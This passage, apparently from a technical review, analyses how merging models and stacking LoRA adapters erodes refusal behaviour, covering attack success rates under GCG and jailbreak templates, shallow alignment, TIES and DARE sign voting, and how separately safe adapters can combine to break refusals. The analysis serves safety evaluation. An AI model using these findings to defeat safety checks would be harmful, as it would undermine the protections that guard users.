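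That conclusion can't be extended to merges of several skills, because each merge in the grid has a single expert. Linear interpolation between an aligned model and one expert fine-tuned from it gives the same weights as task arithmetic, and TIES has no sign conflicts between experts to resolve, so the grid could not have shown much difference between methods. Linear interpolation and task arithmetic should produce the same model, so the gaps of up to 2.6 points between their ASRs give a rough idea of the noise.

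### What the maths skill did to refusals

All 40 maths merges on Qwen and Llama had a lower attack success rate than the unmerged model. The rates ranged from 8.3% to 18.0% for Qwen and from 6.0% to 8.3% for Llama. The models probably did not learn to refuse from maths problems, and Ma and colleagues do not believe they did.

The merged models' lower ASR came largely from copyright requests, where they gave fewer answers that were wrongly counted as harmful. Roughly a quarter of the requests ask for copyrighted text, and HarmBench's official rule counts such an answer as harmful only if a hash comparison finds that it reproduces the original. Ma and colleagues instead had their two judges score these requests like all the others. The judges flagged 21% of the answers, while the official check flagged none.

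The published figures do not show how large this artefact was. For copyright alone to explain Qwen's fall of nearly ten points, the share of flagged copyright answers would have had to drop by almost 40 points. That is possible, because the 21% is an average over merged and unmerged models, but the paper does not break the fall down by category. In these figures, the maths skill did not raise the ASR of either model.

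In Mistral, by contrast, both ingredients raised ASR, from 48% to between 51% and 65% in Ma and colleagues' summary, although individual maths merges ranged from 50.0% to 66.5%. Sampling error on 400 requests is at most about five points either way, so the smallest increases could be noise, but the larger ones could not. At full strength, the maths skill raised ASR exactly as much as the refusal-removed model did, and at strengths of 0.4 and 0.6 it raised it more.

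Ma and colleagues infer that a strongly aligned model keeps its alignment after a harmless merge, while any merge erodes the alignment of a weakly aligned one. This is reasonable, but it rests on one weakly aligned model, Mistral, which differs from the other two in more than how well it refuses. A second weakly aligned model that kept its alignment after merging the maths skill would disprove the rule.

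The kind of skill also matters. Ma and colleagues trained a programming adapter for Qwen with the same recipe, and merging it raised the ASR from 20% to 24%, which is within sampling error. Merging an adapter trained on Alpaca, the general instruction-following dataset that Qi and colleagues used in 2023, raised the ASR to 28%, a small but probably real increase. Neither Ma and colleagues' weight-based screening measure nor their repair method, SubSafe-Merge, detected this increase.

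*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports a similar result for Dolly, another general instruction set. After one pass of LoRA training on Dolly at a high learning rate, harmfulness rose substantially in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and in the 14B and 32B Qwen2.5 models. General instruction data does more damage than maths data, possibly because its examples show immediate compliance with many kinds of instruction, whereas maths data covers one narrow kind.

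*DataShield* (2026) examined how training on harmless instructions changes a model's internal activations on harmful and harmless prompts. After training, the activations for the two kinds of prompt were still clearly separable but had shifted towards compliance. The fine-tuned models apparently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but answered more of the harmful ones.

### The same skill can look safe or unsafe

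Ma and colleagues' result on maths disagrees with *RefusalGuard*, which found that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model on which the maths merges had the lowest ASR. A single adapter merged at λ = 1 is the fine-tuned model, so the two results are comparable in principle, but the studies used different training data, requests and judges.

Differences of that kind can determine whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less safe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four aligned models on five harmless datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts from four sources. After fine-tuning on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one source, SORRY-Bench, but more often on another,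 a set of 500 BeaverTails prompts with clearly harmful intent.

The training data can also make the harmfulness measurement unreliable. Qwen3-4B gave harmful answers 27.0% of the time before fine-tuning, according to Llama Guard 3. The rate was 8.5% for the most accurate version fine-tuned on GSM8K and 5.2% for the one fine-tuned on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. It was 48.7% for the version fine-tuned on ARC, the school science questions.

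Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that models trained on ARC learned to reply with a single letter, even to harmful requests, and that Llama Guard labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Ma and colleagues' two-judge rule gives some protection against this mislabelling, because the HarmBench classifier is instructed not to count vague or very short answers.

The length of training also matters. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' runs, the rate of harmful answers generally rose during the first two passes over the data and fell in later ones. They could not explain why. Ma and colleagues trained their adapters for only one pass, so they may have stopped while the rate was still rising. Training for longer on the same data might produce a different merged model.

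### A control measurement close to zero

Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) report the most reassuring results on harmless merges, as a control measurement in their attack paper, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*. They fine-tuned six aligned chat models separately on Alpaca, Dolly, GSM8K and two programming datasets, then merged the resulting experts in pairs, making ten merges per model. They tested each merged model with plain harmful requests from AdvBench. The average attack success rate was 0.0% for both Llama-2 models, 1% for Llama-3-8B, 3% for Qwen-7B, and 4% for DeepSeek-7B and Gemma-7B.

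Some of these two-expert merges include Alpaca, which raised the score of Ma and colleagues' Qwen merge by eight points. The results are still compatible because the two experiments differ in several ways that affect the score.

The requests explain much of the gap. AdvBench is a list of short, direct harmful instructions, which modern chat models mostly refuse. HarmBench mixes such instructions with "contextual" requests, which supply some background and ask for something specific to it. *HarmBench* (2024), the paper that introduced the collection, gives ASRs for unmerged models on each part. On direct requests without any attack, the results were:

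| Unmerged model | Standard requests (%) | Contextual (%) | Copyright (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat | 7.0 | 34.0 | 4.0 | 13.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.0 | 86.0 | 7.0 | about 46 |

Qwen-7B-Chat, one of the models that Zhe and colleagues merged, gave harmful answers to 13% of HarmBench's requests before merging and 3% of AdvBench's after merging. A test that the original model passes almost perfectly can detect a large loss of refusals but will miss a small one.

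The studies also started from different models. Llama-2's safety alignment is unusually hard to change, and Zhe and colleagues tested no model as weakly aligned as Mistral, which showed the clearest harm in Ma and colleagues' grid.

The remaining difference is fine-tuning strength. Zhe and colleagues trained for one pass at a learning rate of 0.00001. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K for six passes at ten times that rate and found a high ASR on AdvBench when training and testing used the same prompt template. AdvBench can therefore detect a loss of refusals in this model after heavier training. The control measurement shows that merges of lightly fine-tuned experts can keep refusing blunt requests, but it does not cover heavily trained experts or requests that the aligned model already had difficulty with.

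### Refusal in the first few tokens

Shallow alignment may explain both why a little harmless training can undo refusals and why a model that passes a static test can still be easy to break. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call alignment *shallow* if it changes a model's output mainly over the first few tokens of its answer.

Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". To test how much these openings matter, the researchers made the pretrained Llama-2-7B begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. For the pretrained Gemma-7B, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Neither model had received any safety training, but both had learned from ordinary text that a refusal normally continues as a refusal.

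A second experiment compared aligned and pretrained models one token at a time. The researchers collected a harmful answer y to each request x. At each position k, they gave both models the request and the part of the answer before that position, written y_<k, and measured how far apart their predictions for the next token were:

D_KL( π_aligned(· | x, y_<k) ‖ π_pretrained(· | x, y_<k) )

Here π is a model's probability distribution over the next token, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence between the aligned and pretrained models was much larger over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the aligned model predicted almost the same continuation as the pretrained one. When aligned models began with the first few tokens of a harmful answer, the share of responses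 that went on to be harmful rose from almost zero to more than half as the number of those tokens grew.

Safety training can succeed by changing only the first few tokens of a model's answers, which Qi, Panda and colleagues trace to the training data. People who write example refusals do not write ones that start by helping and stop halfway, so instruction tuning contains no such cases. Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces a harmful opening to penalise.

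Fine-tuning then has little to undo. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. The largest changes were in the first tokens of the answer. They argue that harmless fine-tuning probably erodes refusals in the same way, but this extrapolates from an experiment with harmful data.

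This account is widely accepted. *ShallowDefend* (2026), for example, treats shallow alignment as a known property of current models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) more cautiously concludes that the evidence fits the hypothesis in selected models and settings, but does not show that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that when the tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn were inserted into the middle of a harmful answer, the model's internal state distinguished harmful from harmless content, and did so more clearly the later the tokens were inserted. A model can therefore recognize harm far into an answer even where its refusal is shallow, which agrees with *DataShield*'s finding about models after harmless fine-tuning.

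Suppose a model refuses a request when a score m is above zero, where m measures how strongly it favors a refusing opening over a compliant one. A merge that lowers every score by 2 turns a refusal with m = 1 into an answer but leaves refusals with m = 4 and m = 8 in place, with new scores of 2 and 6. A weakly aligned model with many small scores would lose refusals after a harmless merge, as Mistral did. A static test records only whether m is above zero, so it gives the same result for 2 and 6, but an attack that lowers the score by a further 3 would break only the refusal at 2. Ma and colleagues did not measure such scores, so this is an illustration, though it fits their next result.

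### Merges that pass a static test

Ma and colleagues also ran the gradient-based GCG attack on the three main models and their merges, using a random 50 of the 400 requests. For comparison, they scored the static test on the same 50 requests. The table covers the aligned models and their maths merges.

| Model | Maths coefficient λ | Static ASR (%) | ASR under GCG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | unmerged | 24 | 48 |
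| | 0.2 | 24 | 38 |
| | 0.6 | 10 | 28 |
| | 1.0 | 12 | 36 |
| Llama | unmerged | 20 | 22 |
| | 0.2 | 8 | 6 |
| | 0.6 | 6 | 12 |
| | 1.0 | 4 | 10 |
| Mistral | unmerged | 50 | 50 |
| | 0.2 | 54 | 58 |
| | 0.6 | 64 | 54 |
| | 1.0 | 58 | 56 |

On a static test, Qwen's merges at 0.6 and 1.0 look about as safe as Llama's. Under attack, Qwen's merges reached 28% to 38%, while Llama's stayed at 12% or less. A longer attack raised Qwen to 40% and left Llama at 12%. Mistral was already so unsafe that the attack did not consistently make it worse.

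Unmerged Qwen reached 48% under the same attack, more than any of its maths merges. The merges inherited a weakness that Qwen already had, and nothing in the table suggests that adding the maths skill made it worse. Ma and colleagues attribute the merges' lower rates largely to the copyright artefact that also lowered the static scores, along with the noise of a 50-request sample, so these rates are not evidence that merging added protection.

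Ma and colleagues then tested three more models, this time mainly with the attack built from public jailbreak templates. All merges here use the maths skill at λ = 0.6, and all figures are ASRs in percent.

| Model | Static, unmerged | Static, merged | Templates, unmerged | Templates, merged | GCG, unmerged | GCG, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20 | 10 | 76 | 70 | 48 | 28 |
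| Qwen2.5-14B | 8 | 14 | 54 | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2 | 2 | 64 | 60 | 0 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 14 | 16 | 14 | 28 | 32 |

Gemma's merge is the most striking case, with the lowest static ASR of the six maths merges (2%) but 60% under the templates. Unmerged Gemma reached 64%, so the weakness was again there before the merge. Llama's maths merges reached 22% to 24% under the templates, far below Qwen's but about twice their ASR under GCG, so "robust" here means robust to a particular attack with a particular budget.

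The two attacks also rank the models differently. Gemma looks fragile and Phi-4-mini robust under the templates, but under GCG Gemma's merge has an ASR of only 4%, while Phi-4-mini's reaches 32%, higher than that of the Qwen2.5-7B merge. Ma and colleagues prefer the templates for this comparison, arguing that GCG with a short budget works unevenly across model families. They are probably right about Gemma, since a 60% success rate with one attack shows that the model can be broken even if another attack fails. The case for calling Phi-4-mini robust is weaker, because GCG raised its merge's ASR from about 14% to 32%, breaking roughly a fifth of the refusals.

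The templates are also a fixed list, so their wording is not tuned to the particular model as it is in GCG. On the Qwen2.5-7B merge, one of the six templates scored 74%, slightly more than the 70% from the whole set. A developer could therefore have found this weakness with an ordinary static test that used different wording.

Qwen2.5-14B is the only model on which merging may have made an attack more effective. Its ASR under the templates rose from 54% to 70%, but with 50 requests the 95% intervals overlap (roughly 40–67% and 56–81%). Under GCG, its ASR fell from 20% to 10%. These results do not show whether the maths skill did any harm to this model, and repeating the test on all 400 requests would be an easy way to find out.

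### How firm the adaptive results are

Samples of 50 are small for comparing merges, but Ma and colleagues used the same requests with and without the GCG attack, which allows a more sensitive paired test. In Qwen's maths merge at λ = 0.6, eight requests that had been safe became unsafe under the attack, and none went the other way. If the attack made no difference, the chance of a split at least that lopsided would be 0.8%. The probability was also 0.8% at λ = 1.0, but 21% at λ = 0.2.

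The researchers did not correct for testing 21 configurations, and neither of the strong results would remain statistically significant under the strictest standard correction. Pooling Qwen's maths merges gives firmer evidence. The attack raised their ASR by 17 points on average, with a 95% interval of 9 to 25. Leaving out the 13 copyright requests, where the judges were least reliable, raised the estimate to 25 points.

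The judges are a fairly small concern, because Qwen's merges were still about three times as vulnerable as Llama's when the HarmBench classifier was the only judge. That classifier matched human labels better than the two-judge rule did.

Ma and colleagues also departed from their plan. Before running the study, they had decided to make a uniform gap between static and adaptive ASR their headline result only if the average gap exceeded 15 points and its confidence interval excluded 10. The gap instead varied widely between models, averaging about 20 points for Qwen and its maths merges, 3 for Llama and its merges, and close to zero for Mistral.

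They instead made the absence of a relationship between static and adaptive safety the main finding, and acknowledged that this deviated from the rule. They also disclosed that an earlier, non-random choice of requests had inflated the gap to about 25 points. Their openness is to their credit, but they settled on the headline claim after seeing the data. The contrast between Qwen and Llama holds up under three kinds of attack, but the wider claim about six models depends more on which attack one trusts.

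## How magnitude and sign rules decide which behaviour survives

The merges in Ma and colleagues' grid each involved a single skill. When a merge has two or more experts, one may have raised a weight that another lowered, and the merging method determines the weight's final value. Plain averaging takes the mean of the changes. Song and Zheng class TIES and DARE as sparsification methods because they set part of each task vector to zero. Neither method tests the model's behaviour, as TIES uses only the size and sign of each change and DARE doesn't use even those.

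### Trimming and voting in TIES

Yadav, Tam and colleagues (2023), in *TIES-Merging*, started from the finding that most of what fine-tuning changes is redundant. Across eleven fine-tuned models, performance stayed about the same when they kept only the largest 20% of the entries in each task vector and reset the rest. Averaging a redundant entry with an important one from another expert shrinks the important one to no purpose, and averaging two important entries of opposite sign can cancel both. TIES tries to prevent this in three steps:

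1. Trim each task vector separately, keeping a fixed share of its largest entries (by absolute value) and setting the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight by adding up the trimmed entries from all the experts and taking the sign of the total.
3. Average the entries that have the elected sign, leaving out zeros and entries of the opposite sign, then multiply the result by λ and add it to the reference model.

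Suppose one expert has learned to refuse attacks and another, a classifier, has learned to grade how harmful a prompt is. Each task vector has four entries, of which TIES keeps the three largest in magnitude, and λ is 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Classifier vector | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.1 |
| Refusal, trimmed | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
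| Classifier, trimmed | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | 0.7 | −0.65 | 0 | 0.6 |
| TIES result | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |

The result is the trimmed refusal vector, and nothing from the classifier remains. A plain average would have given (0.35, −0.325, 0.075, 0.3), which contains both vectors at half strength.

When two experts change a weight in opposite directions, TIES keeps the larger change, however small the margin. If the classifier's training had produced the same changes eight times as large, (−1.6, 1.2, 0.4, −0.8), TIES would return (−1.6, 1.2, 0, −0.8), and the merge would have lost the refusal training instead.

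The vote is based on the assumption that larger changes matter more. There is good evidence for this within one task vector. When Yadav and colleagues flipped the signs of the largest 20% to 30% of entries, performance collapsed, while flipping the remaining 70% to 80% made little difference. The assumption is much weaker between task vectors, because a vector's size also depends on the learning rate and the number of training steps.

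Yadav and colleagues also measured how much performance the sign vote loses. TIES merges averaged 66.4% on their eleven language tasks. Taking the signs from a model trained jointly on all eleven tasks raised the average to 72.0%, close to that model's own 73.1%. Most of the gap between TIES and joint training therefore came from choosing the wrong signs.

### Random dropping in DARE

DARE, which Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, introduced, sets each entry δ of a task vector to zero with probability p and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p). The expected value of an entry is then

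p · 0 + (1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) = δ,

so the expected output of a linear layer does not change. With p = 0.5, one possible draw from the refusal vector above is (1.8, 0, 0, 1.4). Any single draw is noisy. At p = 0.9, the standard deviation of an entry is three times the entry's own size. DARE works anyway because each output of a layer sums thousands of such terms and much of the noise cancels.

Yu and colleagues found that they could drop 90% of the weight changes made by fine-tuning in several models, and 99% in a 70-billion-parameter mathematics model, with little effect on performance, provided they rescaled the remaining changes. Without rescaling, dropping even 30% or 40% noticeably hurt the models.

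DARE also needs the changes to be small, roughly within 0.002 per weight, so the choice of reference model matters. WizardCoder-Python-13B comes from Code Llama, a version of Llama 2 trained much further on code. With its changes computed from Llama 2 instead of Code Llama, dropping only 10% of them cut its score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 63.4% to zero.

DARE does not compare experts, so developers combine it with a method that does. In DARE-TIES, random dropping largely replaces trimming before the sign vote. With two experts and p = 0.5, both have a surviving entry at only about a quarter of the weights. At another quarter, only the smaller vector's entry survives, at twice its original size and with no opposing entry to outvote it. Random dropping can therefore protect part of a small task vector from the sign vote.

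Which skills survive a merge can depend heavily on the method. Yu and colleagues merged WizardLM-13B, which follows instructions, with WizardMath-13B, which alone scored 64.2% on GSM8K. Task arithmetic kept the maths skill, with a score of 66.3%. TIES kept instruction following but cut the GSM8K score to 15.8%, and adding DARE raised it only to 36.2%.

A TIES merge of WizardLM with a code model scored 0% on HumanEval, although the two parents scored 36.6% and 23.8%. Yet when all three models were merged with TIES, the GSM8K score recovered to 62.6%. Scores like these are hard to predict from the parent models. Yu and colleagues did not test refusals, but neither algorithm treats a refusal differently from a maths skill.

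### Two safety skills in one small model

In July 2026, Choudhary and colleagues made Gemma merges that combined two safety experts, a harm grader and a jailbreak refuser. They fine-tuned all the weights of both experts, with the same learning rate and three passes over the data. But the grader learned from about 9,000 examples in CARES, a set of medical prompts with four levels of harmfulness, and the refuser from almost 262,000 in WildJailbreak.

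They merged the two with equal weights, then repeated the experiment with a refuser trained on only 9,000 examples. The table shows the results of both runs in percent. It omits SLERP because its scores were within half a point of the linear average in each.

| Model | Harm grading, full data | Attacks refused, full data | Harmless prompts answered, full data | Harm grading, equal data | Attacks refused, equal data | Harmless prompts answered, equal data |
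|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Gemma | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Grader | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Refuser | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 | 0.4 | 77.0 | 69.1 |
| Linear average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 | 10.5 | 58.8 | 81.9 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 | 0.4 | 69.2 | 79.1 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 | 20.0 | 29.2 | 92.4 |

With the full data, every merged model refused 81% to 85% of attacks, but grading accuracy fell from 77% to at most 12.9%. The TIES and DARE-TIES merges were very close to the refuser and, like it, refused about a quarter of harmless prompts. A developer who measured only resistance to attacks would have judged all of these merges successful.

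The grading scores are lower than guessing would produce. Picking one of four levels at random would score about 25% if the levels were equally common, but the TIES merge scored 0.6%, so most of its answers were probably not grades. The merge may have reduced the model's tendency to reply with a grade more than its ability to recognise harm. A test on the model's internal activations could show which loss was greater.

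The two skills conflict on harmful prompts, although Choudhary and colleagues describe them as complementary. The grader responds with a grade, and the refuser declines. A merged model that opens with a refusal will fail the grading test even if its weights still contain much of what the grader learned.

### How far size explains the result

The two task vectors were almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of 0.011, rather than opposed. In every layer the refuser's vector was four to five times as long as the grader's, with norms of 0.84 to 1.41 against 0.20 to 0.35. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the collapse to this difference in length.

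Yoshida, Naraki and colleagues (2025), in *DisTaC*, give the geometry. If two task vectors are orthogonal and the shorter is δ times as long as the longer, their sum has a cosine of

1/√(1 + δ²) with the longer vector and δ/√(1 + δ²) with the shorter.

For a ratio of 4.5, δ is 0.22 and the cosines are 0.98 and 0.22, so the merged change points almost entirely in the refuser's direction.

The merged weights still contain the grader's changes, because the sum includes all of the shorter vector. A skill suffers when the longer vector also changes the model's outputs on that skill's prompts, which is likely here because both experts learned to respond to harmful prompts. The cosine shows which expert the merged weights resemble more, but it does not predict how much of the other expert's skill will survive.

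An experiment with image classifiers supports the idea that a size difference alone can reduce a merged model's accuracy. Yoshida and colleagues merged eight experts, one of them trained at ten times the learning rate of the others, which made its task vector five to seven times longer than it would otherwise have been. The average accuracy of TIES merges fell from 74.0% to 59.1%. The accuracy of task arithmetic merges fell less, from 70.4% to 63.6%, as one would expect if the sign vote in TIES adds to the problem.

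In the Gemma merges, the refuser had the larger entry in 73.5% of the sign conflicts. Choudhary and colleagues say that trimming also favours the larger vector, but Yadav and colleagues' algorithm trims each vector against its own entries, so a short vector keeps the same share of its entries as a long one.

The 73.5% also means that the grader's sign prevailed in more than a quarter of the conflicts. If the two vectors agreed in sign on about half of the weights, as their near-zero cosine suggests, the grader's sign was kept on more than 60% of all weights. Grading accuracy was still 0.6%, so keeping most of the grader's signs was not enough to preserve the behaviour.

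Size explains the result of linear averaging less well, because averaging halves both vectors without a vote. Half of the grader's vector may be too little to make Gemma give grades, even without the refuser. Averaging the grader with the original Gemma would test this, but Choudhary and colleagues did not run that merge.

### The rerun with equal data

Cutting the refuser's training data to 9,000 examples reduced the share of its weights that moved by more than 0.002 from 0.10% to 0.002%. Grading did not recover. It fell slightly under the linear average, from 12.7% to 10.5%, and stayed below 1% under TIES, which suggests that the size of the changes is not the whole explanation.

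DARE-TIES reversed the outcome, with the best grading accuracy of any merge, at 20.0%, and the weakest refusal, at 29.2%. The original Gemma refuses 28.7% of attacks and answers 92.9% of harmless prompts, so on both measures this merge behaved as if the refusal training had never happened. It also mostly lost the grading skill, since 20.0% is no better than guessing and far below the grader's original 77.0%.

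Choudhary and colleagues suggest that DARE removed enough of the refuser's smaller changes for the grader's to survive. But DARE drops changes at random, regardless of their size, and removes the same expected share of both vectors, so this cannot be the full explanation. Each merge has only one reported score, and another random draw might have given a different balance. Repeating the DARE-TIES merge with several random seeds would show how much of the reversal was due to chance.

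They read the rerun as causal support for the size explanation, with the caveat that the retrained refuser was also weaker, at 77.0% against 88.0%. The result fits the idea that vector size matters when a method uses sign voting, but grading still failed under the linear average, which points to another cause, such as halving or the competition between refusing and grading.

### Attention heads that remain after the skill has gone

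Choudhary and colleagues also looked for where merging damaged the grader. Gemma-3-1B has 104 attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text. For each model, they used an evolutionary algorithm to search for the smallest set of heads that kept performance within 3% of the baseline when the other heads' outputs were fixed at their average. The set had 76 heads for the grader and 63 for the refuser, and 46 heads were in both.

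The table shows how many of these heads each full-data merge still needed.

| Merge | Heads needed, of 104 | Grader's heads among them, of 76 | Grader-only heads, of 30 | Refuser-only heads, of 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear average | 64 (62%) | 42 (55%) | 13 | 14 |
| SLERP | 66 (63%) | 49 (64%) | 20 | 12 |
| TIES | 54 (52%) | 37 (49%) | 13 | 13 |
| DARE-TIES | 60 (58%) | 47 (62%) | 18 | 5 |

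All four merges kept about half or more of the grader's heads but almost none of its accuracy. Choudhary and colleagues conclude that a head can survive a merge but lose its function, because its weights no longer compute what they did before. Finding the same components in use in a merged model is therefore no evidence that a safety behaviour still works.

The details are less reliable. Each set contains about the same share of the grader's heads as of all heads, so a random set of the same size would have overlapped with the grader's heads about as much. The linear and SLERP merges have nearly identical weights, yet the search kept 13 grader-only heads in one and 20 in the other. Differences of that size between merging methods may be noise, and Choudhary and colleagues treat each set as one valid solution among several.

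### When refusal is the smaller change

Refusal survived most of these merges because its training had produced the larger vector, but refusal training is not guaranteed to do so. Whether refusals count in the sign vote depends on the reference model.

If the reference is the aligned model and the experts were fine-tuned from it, TIES chooses signs using only the changes from skill training. If the reference is the pretrained model, the change from alignment training, s, enters the merge as the aligned model's task vector, and a skill expert with larger changes of the opposite sign can override it.

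The vote can also worsen the loss of alignment when the reference is aligned but the experts came from a pretrained model, as in Hammoud and colleagues' three-model Mistral merges. The experts' task vectors then all contain −s, so their signs tend to agree in the direction that undoes the alignment, and the vote favours that direction.

An obvious remedy is to scale all the task vectors to the same length before merging. Choudhary and colleagues name this as the test that would separate size from other causes, but they did not run it. Results from vision models suggest that it would need care. In *Task Alignment*, de Jorge, de Souza and colleagues (2026) found that merging worked best when task vectors were small and similar in length, but the merged models did not perform well when every vector was shrunk to the length of the shortest before averaging.

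Yoshida and colleagues had more success by shrinking only the longest vector and then briefly training that expert to reproduce its original predictions. This brought the accuracy of their TIES merges back to 73.1%, close to the 74.0% they reached without the size difference. They advise against stretching short vectors, because accuracy held up when they scaled a vector down but fell when they scaled it up. Their experiments cover only classification tasks, not a chat model's free-form answers.

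In the Gemma study, shrinking the refuser's vector to a quarter of its length might by itself make the model refuse less, which is the same confound as in the equal-data run. A useful norm-matched experiment would therefore also test the shrunken refuser alone.

Choudhary and colleagues studied one model with a billion parameters and one pair of skills, always with equal merge weights, and did not measure general ability. Other merge weights might preserve both skills better. A larger model might also have more capacity for both, but nobody has tested this on the same pair.

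Uneven losses also occur in larger models and on tasks unrelated to safety. In one merge of 14 tasks in *HR-Merge* (2026), the worst-affected task kept 78.0% of its expert's accuracy, and the paper's correction raised that to 81.9%. The correction is tuned on each task's validation accuracy, so it could protect refusal, harm grading or answers to harmless prompts only if a developer included a separate test for each.

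## Stacking LoRA adapters, and why checking each one is not enough

A developer who merges whole models can test the result once before releasing it. But users often combine LoRA adapters later, by downloading several and loading them onto one aligned model. Each adapter may have passed its own safety test. How well those tests predict the safety of the combined model depends on how the adapters' effects add up, both in the weights and in the model's answers.

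### The arithmetic of a stack

For one weight matrix W, a model with several adapters loaded runs with

W + Σ s_i B_i A_i,

where B_i and A_i are adapter i's two thin matrices and s_i is its scale. The scale is usually α/r, a constant α divided by the adapter's rank r. Ding (2026), in *Colluding LoRA*, used 32 for both, which makes the scale 1. Each of Ding's adapters for Llama-3-8B-Instruct held 27.3 million numbers, 0.34% of the model's total.

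Averaging k adapters divides the whole sum by k. Stacking at full strength skips the division, so the stacked update is always k times as long as the averaged one. How long either of them gets depends on the directions of the individual updates. If there are k updates of equal length L, and every pair has cosine similarity c, the length of their sum is

L·√(k(1 + (k − 1)c)).

The table gives lengths as multiples of a single adapter's update.

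| Adapters | Stack, unrelated directions (c = 0) | Stack, same direction (c = 1) | Average, unrelated directions | Average, same direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 20 | 0.22 | 1 |

Choudhary and colleagues' two Gemma vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.011, so c = 0 is probably the better guess for unrelated skills. Even with c = 0, twenty adapters at full strength move the weights more than four times as far as any one of them alone.

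Averaging adapters gives an update of the same rank as summing them. That rank is at most the sum of the adapters' ranks, so twenty rank-32 adapters can produce an update of rank 640 in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. Adapter i has no effect on a layer's input x if A_i x = 0. One rank-32 adapter leaves at least 4,064 of the 4,096 input directions unaffected, while a stack of twenty may leave only 3,456 unaffected. Real inputs mix many directions, so even one adapter usually has some effect on every input, but a stack leaves less of the aligned layer unchanged.

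There are several ways to combine adapters, and they do not all produce the sum above:

- A program can add each product s_i B_i A_i to W permanently, or keep the adapters separate and add their outputs while the model runs. Within a linear layer these give the same result, because (W + Σ s_i B_i A_i)x = Wx + Σ s_i B_i(A_i x).
- Concatenation places the B matrices side by side and the A matrices on top of one another. The product of the two larger matrices is again the sum. Gudipudi, Vipparla and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters*, combined two adapters this way with weights 1 − λ and λ, and found the results more reliable when the weights summed to 1.
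- Adding the thin matrices separately gives (B₁ + B₂)(A₁ + A₂) = B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁. The result has the rank of a single adapter and takes up no more space, but nobody trained or tested the last two terms.
- TIES and DARE can treat each product as an ordinary task vector. KnOTS, one of the methods that *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* covers, first rewrites the updates in a shared set of directions and then applies another merging method to them.

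### Four adapters that each pass

As an example with invented numbers, suppose an aligned model refuses a certain harmful request as long as a score m, called the margin, stays above zero. The margin starts at 1.0. Each of four adapters lowers it by 0.3, and their effects add.

| Adapters loaded | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.7 | refuses |
| Any two | 0.4 | refuses |
| Any three | 0.1 | refuses |
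| All four | −0.2 | answers |
| Average of the four | 0.7 | refuses |

Someone could test each of four adapters, every pair and every trio, fourteen tests in all, and find nothing wrong. The average of all four passes because it applies each adapter at a quarter of its strength.

A pass/fail test does not record the margins needed to predict this failure. Four margin measurements would be enough, since 1.0 − 4 × 0.3 = −0.2. So checking adapters one at a time would work if their effects really added and the tests measured the margin on each request.

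Testing only the full stack would cover every smaller combination if each adapter lowered the margin, since the full stack would then be the worst case, but some adapters may raise it. If a fifth adapter raised the margin by 0.5, the stack of five would pass with a margin of 0.3, and a user who then unloaded the fifth would be left with the four that fail.

### When the effects do not add

The output of a neural network is not a linear function of its weights. Take two successive layers, W₁ and W₂, and ignore the activation function between them. If one adapter changes the first layer by D₁ and another changes the second by D₂, the two layers together compute

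(W₂ + D₂)(W₁ + D₁) = W₂W₁ + W₂D₁ + D₂W₁ + D₂D₁.

The last term appears only when both adapters are loaded. Ding's adapters for Llama changed four matrices in each of 32 layers, so a real stack has many such terms.

Activation functions cause another kind of interaction between adapters. Suppose a hidden unit outputs zero until its input exceeds 1, and then outputs the excess. Its input is normally 0 on some harmful request, and two adapters each raise it by 0.6. With either adapter alone the unit still outputs zero, but with both it outputs 0.2. If that output pushes the model towards complying, testing each adapter separately will show no effect, however precisely the tests measure the margin.

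For small changes, a second-order approximation covers both cases:

m(θ + τ₁ + τ₂) ≈ m(θ) + d₁ + d₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂.

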